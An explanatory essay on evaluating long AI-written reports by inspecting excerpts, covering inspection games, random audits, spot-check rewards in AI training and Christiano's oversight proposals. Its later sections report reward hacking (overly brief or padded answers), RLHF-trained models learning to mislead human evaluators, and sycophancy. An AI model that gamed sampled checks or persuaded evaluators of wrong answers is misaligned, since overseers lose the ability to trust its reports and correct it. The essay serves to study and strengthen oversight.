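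The page images achieve about 60% of the possible improvement over the 50% expected from guessing, and the single image achieves just over half. Careful researchers may also produce careful figures, or reviewers may be impressed by appearances. Either would let a glance predict the verdict, but the glance would be a guide to quality only in the first case. Authors had also revised the ICLR papers after seeing their reviews, so these versions may contain traces of how the reviewing went.

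The predictions were most accurate for papers that reviewers rated very high or very low. For papers in the middle, all the programs that Konan and colleagues tested were about as accurate as guessing. A quick look therefore seems most useful for the papers that are easiest to decide on.

### AI reviewers at conferences

Submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled in five years, reaching 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that reviewing them takes about 184,000 hours, at three two-hour reviews per paper. Conferences have begun to give AI systems some of the work.

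For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. In a survey with 5,834 responses, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% judged them not useful. The organizers reported that the AI system misread some equations and tables. A review can seem useful and still be inaccurate, and a survey can't detect errors that both the AI system and the human reviewers missed.

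At Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI systems, three AI reviewers scored each of 253 papers from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 and accepted 48, so they agreed with 61% of the AI reviewers' positive verdicts. Nobody knows how many of the other 174 papers the experts would have accepted.

Human reviewers use AI systems too. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. If several reviewers of a paper rely on the same model, their errors will no longer be independent, and they may agree more often without being right more often. If so, a repeat of the NeurIPS experiment would make reviewing look more reliable than before when it was not.

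### Scoring against comparing

People who judge AI outputs can reduce the noise by changing the question. One common method is to score each output with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. Another is to show a judge two outputs and ask which is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court filing or revising a contract clause.

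For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following different instructions for each level. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs of answers in the intended order, per judgment | 54.2% | 66.9% |

Comparisons also took less than half the time. A single lawyer, however experienced, got the order wrong a third of the time. The gap between 66.9% and 0.908 shows how much averaging helps. Each task had about 51 comparisons, or roughly 17 for each of the three possible pairs of answers. If each comparison had a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time.

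The experiment treats the order that Yang and colleagues intended when they wrote the instructions as the "right" one, but a model told to write a weaker answer may sometimes write a good one. This problem is hard to avoid, and it would lower the results of both methods. The rubrics may also have left out whatever made the better answers better, in which case other rubrics might do well. Krishna and colleagues did get more consistent scores for summaries by having people judge each clause than by asking for an overall rating.

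An official with a single water report has nothing to compare it with. The city could commission a second report from another AI system and have several people compare the two chapter by chapter. They would probably identify the better report, but that report might still contain the false $41 million figure. Readers would be more likely to catch the error if they used a rubric that required checking every cost against its source.

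### What researchers report about their human judges

We can't know how reliable a judgment can be without knowing how well human judges agree, and published research often leaves this unclear. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, which examines how researchers evaluate long AI-written texts, lists 20 details that would help others repeat or interpret an evaluation. The two lead researchers and three students checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand for such details. Only around half of the papers included the judges' guidelines, or explained why the researchers chose to measure particular qualities. Very few reported the statistical uncertainty of their results.

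The project also produced some evidence about full readers. After three weeks of training, the three students answered the same yes-or-no questions about five papers, such as whether a paper stated its number of judges. Their answers matched the lead researchers' 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. The questions were factual and the answers could be checked in the papers, so taste can't explain much of the disagreement.

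AI judges are also hard to assess when we don't know how often human judges agree with each other. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the best combination of model and aids agreed with experts 67.4% of the time. That would be a poor result if the experts agreed with each other 95% of the time, but a good one if they agreed only 70% of the time.

Human evaluation is also becoming less common. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* reports that 61% of the papers on long AI-written texts at major language-processing conferences included some human evaluation in 2023, compared with 43% in 2025. Over the same years, more researchers seem to have turned to AI judges, whose accuracy they can check only against human judgments.

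## What happens when the author knows how the work will be inspected

Most tests of excerpts use works whose authors had no reason to treat the inspected part differently. For example, the people whose smiles Murphy and colleagues counted had no reason to smile more in one minute than another. But an author who knows that the official will read the first 30 pages of the water report has a reason to work harder on those pages, so a correlation between the quality of the excerpt and the whole in earlier reports may no longer hold.

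Suppose the author has 300 hours for a 300-page work, and a page that gets *h* hours of work scores 50√*h* out of 100, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Spending one hour on each page gives every page a score of 50. If the author instead spends three hours on each of the first 30 pages, 210 hours remain for the other 270 pages.

| | First 30 pages | Other 270 pages | Whole report |
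|---|---|---|---|
| Same effort on every page | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Extra effort on the opening | 87 | 44 | 48 |

The report gets slightly worse, but the official who reads the opening now gives it 87 instead of 50. If every author did exactly this, the official could subtract the same amount from every score. But some authors will adapt more than others, so the ranking becomes less accurate too. For example, an honest report that scores 70 throughout would lose to this one. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

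### Predictable and random excerpts

Novelists polish their opening chapters for agents, and a report's summary is even easier to polish, because the author can rewrite two pages without touching the other 298. If the inspector instead draws pages at random after the author has finished, every page has the same chance of selection, so the excerpt's expected score is the average score of all 300 pages. The author can't raise it by moving effort from page 200 to page 5. In the example, the best plan is to spend an hour on every page, which is also best for the report.

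The official can announce this method, as long as nobody knows the page numbers until the report is final. The author mustn't be able to revise the report after the draw. The official also has to draw new numbers for each report, because authors could predict a reused list.

Reading the opening as well can still be useful if the official scores it separately. If openings used to outscore random pages by five points and now outscore them by 30, authors have probably started writing for readers who stop early.

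### When cutting a corner pays

Suppose the author gains *g* by cutting a corner, such as not looking up the sources for a page. The official catches the author with probability *q*, and the author then loses *L*, perhaps part of the fee or some future work. The expected profit is *g* − *qL*, so cutting the corner pays when:

*g* > *qL*

Suppose the author saves $50 on each page they don't check, and every unchecked page is bad. The official reads 30 random pages and recognizes any bad page among them. The author pays the penalty once, however many bad pages the official finds.

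| | Gain | Chance of getting caught | Expected loss if *L* is $400 | If *L* is $1,000 | If *L* is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad page | $50 | 10% | $40 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Fifty bad pages | $2,500 | 99.7% | $399 | $997 | $9,969 |

With a penalty of $400, it pays to spoil either one page or fifty, and with $10,000 it pays to do neither. With $1,000, spoiling one page doesn't pay but spoiling fifty does, even though the official is almost certain to catch the author. Someone who has already spoiled 20 pages risks very little more by spoiling another 30. The official can fix this by charging $1,000 for each bad page in the sample. Fifty bad pages would then cost the author $5,000 on average, twice the gain.

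A single false page can also be worth much more than $50. Suppose the false $41 million figure would persuade the city to go ahead with the replacement work, earning the author's firm $5 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter the firm, which may be unable to pay that much. If the official always checks that page, any penalty above $5 million is enough. In general, the chance of inspecting a page must be at least *g*/*L*, so the pages that would be most profitable to falsify need the highest chance of inspection.

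An official who recognizes only half of the bad pages they read has a 5% chance of catching an author with one bad page, so the penalty has to double to compensate. The chance of catching an author with fifty bad pages falls only to about 93%.

The game covers only faults that an author can choose to avoid. A penalty may make an author check more carefully, but it can't prevent errors that the author would still miss.

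### An experiment with audits of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether monitoring and punishment together can control corruption, an idea Olken traces back at least to the economists Becker and Stigler in 1974. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 each. Government auditors normally inspected about 4% of such projects, but in areas Olken chose at random, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

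To find out how much money was missing, Olken had engineers dig ten holes at random places in each finished road and measure the sand, rock and gravel. They combined these measurements with local prices and wages to estimate what the road had really cost, then compared the estimate with the village's accounts. Nobody had told the villages about this survey, so builders had no reason to put the gravel where the engineers would dig.

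In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction are near eight percentage points, but one method of analysis gives only 4.8, which could be due to chance. The absolute levels are less certain than the difference, because they depend on how much material builders lose in normal construction.

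The threat itself seems to have caused the improvement. Missing spending fell about equally in the villages that auditors visited both during and after construction and in those they visited only afterwards.

Even so, about a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. In the inspection game, *q* is the chance that the inspector catches the author and a penalty follows, which can be much lower than the chance of an inspection. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and didn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the main penalty was embarrassment, because auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in those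 villages.

Some corruption may also have moved into hiring. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had received the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of village officials eight points more likely. Olken found some evidence that these jobs were favours, but they might also have gone to people the project's head trusted to work hard. An author who expects the official to check only whether claims are true could similarly put less effort into finding what the report omits.

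Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Some villages distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. The invitations reduced missing wages, perhaps because workers wanted their own pay, but had no effect on missing materials, which cost far more.

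Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that participation did substantially reduce missing spending in villages that expected no audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages that expected one. They suggest that people stop monitoring when they think somebody else is doing it. If that is right, an official who knows that an AI judge also reads the report may read it less carefully.

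The experiment is good evidence that the chance of inspection changes behaviour, since Olken assigned the audits at random and measured the result independently. But it compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance, so it doesn't show how authors would respond to a 10% chance that someone reads a given page.

### Random checks as a reward in AI training

In AI training, the reward replaces the fee and the penalty. The system produces an output, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) notes that training for long documents still commonly gives one reward for the full document. People can't supply that reward if each document takes 50 hours to check, but they could score a random sample of its pages.

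Let *sᵢ* be the score of page *i*, and suppose that the quality of a report is the sum of its *N* page scores, or equivalently their average. The reward is the average score of *n* random pages. Each page is in the sample with probability *n*/*N*, so the expected reward is:

(1/*n*) Σ (*n*/*N*) *sᵢ* = (1/*N*) Σ *sᵢ*

The right-hand side is the reward from scoring every page. For example, a page that scores 0 instead of 90 lowers the average of a 300-page report by 0.3 points. If only 30 pages are sampled, the page has a one in ten chance of being included, and it lowers the average by 3 points when it is, so the expected loss is again 0.3 points.

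Sampling makes each report's reward noisier. For the reports of moderately different quality in the earlier example, the reward from 30 pages will typically be about 3.5 points too high or too low. But training averages over many reports, and for a fixed amount of reading, sampling pages from more reports measures average quality more precisely. Suppose people can check 30,000 pages of such reports. Checking 100 reports in full gives the system's average quality with a standard error of 0.50 points, compared with 0.19 for checking 30 pages from each of 1,000 reports.

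Paul Christiano made an early case for random checking. In the Arbital post *Human in counterfactual loop*, an AI system consults a person about a very small share of its decisions and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds an argument about when to choose the cases to inspect. Developers usually train a system on one set of cases and then use it on others, which may differ in ways nobody anticipated. Christiano proposes that people label a random subset of the real cases, chosen only after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict the choice, the checked cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must also behave well on the others, at least on average. Christiano considers this precaution excessive for most current uses, but values it because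 it takes relatively little effort and should still work for very capable systems.

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes when average behaviour is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people have time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before it does serious harm. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can matter, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always does what people want, to grow no faster than:

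*ρk*√*T*

If *ρk* is 1 and we ignore constant factors, the shortfall is 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million. The average shortfall per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001 because the system keeps learning. Mathematicians can prove this limit for simple kinds of learning but not for neural networks, where Christiano relies on a less formal argument. That argument also works only if the reward is right on average. Christiano warns that even when every decision is small, things could deteriorate over thousands of steps that people don't understand.

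### Faults that add up to more than page scores

The calculation for random pages fails when quality isn't a sum of page scores. If pages 40 and 260 contradict each other, a sample of 30 pages includes both only 1% of the time, so the expected penalty is a hundredth of what a careful reader of the whole work would impose. Making the penalty about 100 times as large would correct the average, but the system would almost never receive it.

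Inspectors who score individual pages don't deduct points for what a report leaves out. A report that omits the difficult comparison between relining and replacing the pipes may even score higher per page, because it contains fewer claims that could be wrong. AI training has produced this effect in short answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common failure in which models rewarded for making few errors learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained to write X-ray reports that score well on a single automatic measure improved only on that measure, and its reports became very short.

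A reward can also encourage true but irrelevant material. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of true claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. But a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised that figure to 54.4% and kept almost all of the gain in accuracy.

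*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models rewarded only for covering every item on a scoring guide wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, their answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the figure rose to 68.0%.

These rewards were based on whole answers, so reading more of each answer wouldn't have helped. For the water report, the city would have to add a separate score for completeness, such as the share of required topics the report covers adequately.

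### Disasters too rare for random checks

A random check may also come too late. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* describes a system that receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. If the system has a bad habit, it will make 99 bad decisions, on average, before feedback corrects one. That may be acceptable if each bad decision wastes an hour, but not if each one costs a city $369 million.

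Christiano illustrates the problem by asking whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The system answers, then answers the same question for 1 to 4,000 and for 4,001 to 8,000. If the three answers are consistent, the checker picks one half at random and splits it in the same way, until the system is answering only whether a single number is prime. A person checks that last answer.

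Suppose the system's only mistake is to think that 1 is prime. Its answer to the original question is wrong, but all its answers are consistent with each other, and the last check exposes the mistake only one time in 8,000. The debate about the report's total costs is similar, except that a debater who knew where the error was would choose the right half every time. Christiano concludes that people need a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

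*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, May 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary training can't reliably prevent such events without strong assumptions, because the system learns from mistakes it has already made. Christiano suggests searching for simulated situations in which the system would cause a catastrophe, and training it on those before using it.

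Such a search can still fail. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try inputs the testers never considered, and that finding extremely rare failures can take too much computing power. The search also depends on a judge who can recognize a catastrophe. Christiano expects powerful systems to take some catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, and thinks the judge should be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the system in training.

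### Training against judges who make mistakes

The argument for random checking holds only if the judge scores each page correctly. If the judge sometimes prefers a persuasive wrong page to a plain correct one, training will favour persuasive wrong pages whether the judge reads a random sample or all 300 pages.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to get high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues compared small models before and after this training, on questions about stories and on programming problems.

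For the stories, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story, which was about 5,000 tokens long. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task and didn't know which version of the model had written them.

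People approved the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after it was trained, but the outputs were barely more correct. The table uses the two reward models that Wen and colleagues tried for the stories, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
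|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The last two columns cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong.)

With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They seem to have tried just as hard after the model was trained as before, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may also be misled.

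The programming reward was itself based on a predictable excerpt of the tests. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, but the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest, which Wen and colleagues chose because evaluators also tended to write a few simple tests. If two tests had been drawn at random each time, the reward would have reflected the share of all the tests that the program passed. Nobody seems to have tried this variation.

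The result for the stories now looks weaker. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up may explain much of the effect. The code cut off each story so early that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the story, so it could hardly reward correct answers. These faults left the model with little to learn except how to be persuasive.

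Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two conditions. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, and the researchers would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there.

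In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers say that such cuts are common in popular training software. They withheld the story from the specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes an official who reads a page without looking up its references. But the author of a water report normally has the sources, and the model being trained mostly didn't. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when neither the author nor the judge can check the facts than of how AI training works in general.

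Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk and say that optimizing for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. Training on these preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

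A more recent experiment suggests that judges do better when they learn about their mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants tried to persuade people of true or false answers. Without feedback, assistants in conversation with people persuaded them of true answers 81% of the time and false answers 48% of the time. When other participants received feedback, their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%, while their reliance on helpful hints barely changed. An official who never finds out which approved reports were wrong can't learn in this way.

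For training, it may therefore be better to check fewer pages more thoroughly. In five hours, the official can spend ten minutes on each of 30 random pages or an hour on each of five. For a single report, the typical sampling error is about 8.9 points with five pages and 3.5 with 30. Averaged over 1,000 reports, these errors shrink to 0.28 and 0.11 points, so the difference hardly matters. But if ten-minute checks overrate pages by five points because some errors look convincing, the average will still be five points too high after 1,000 reports.
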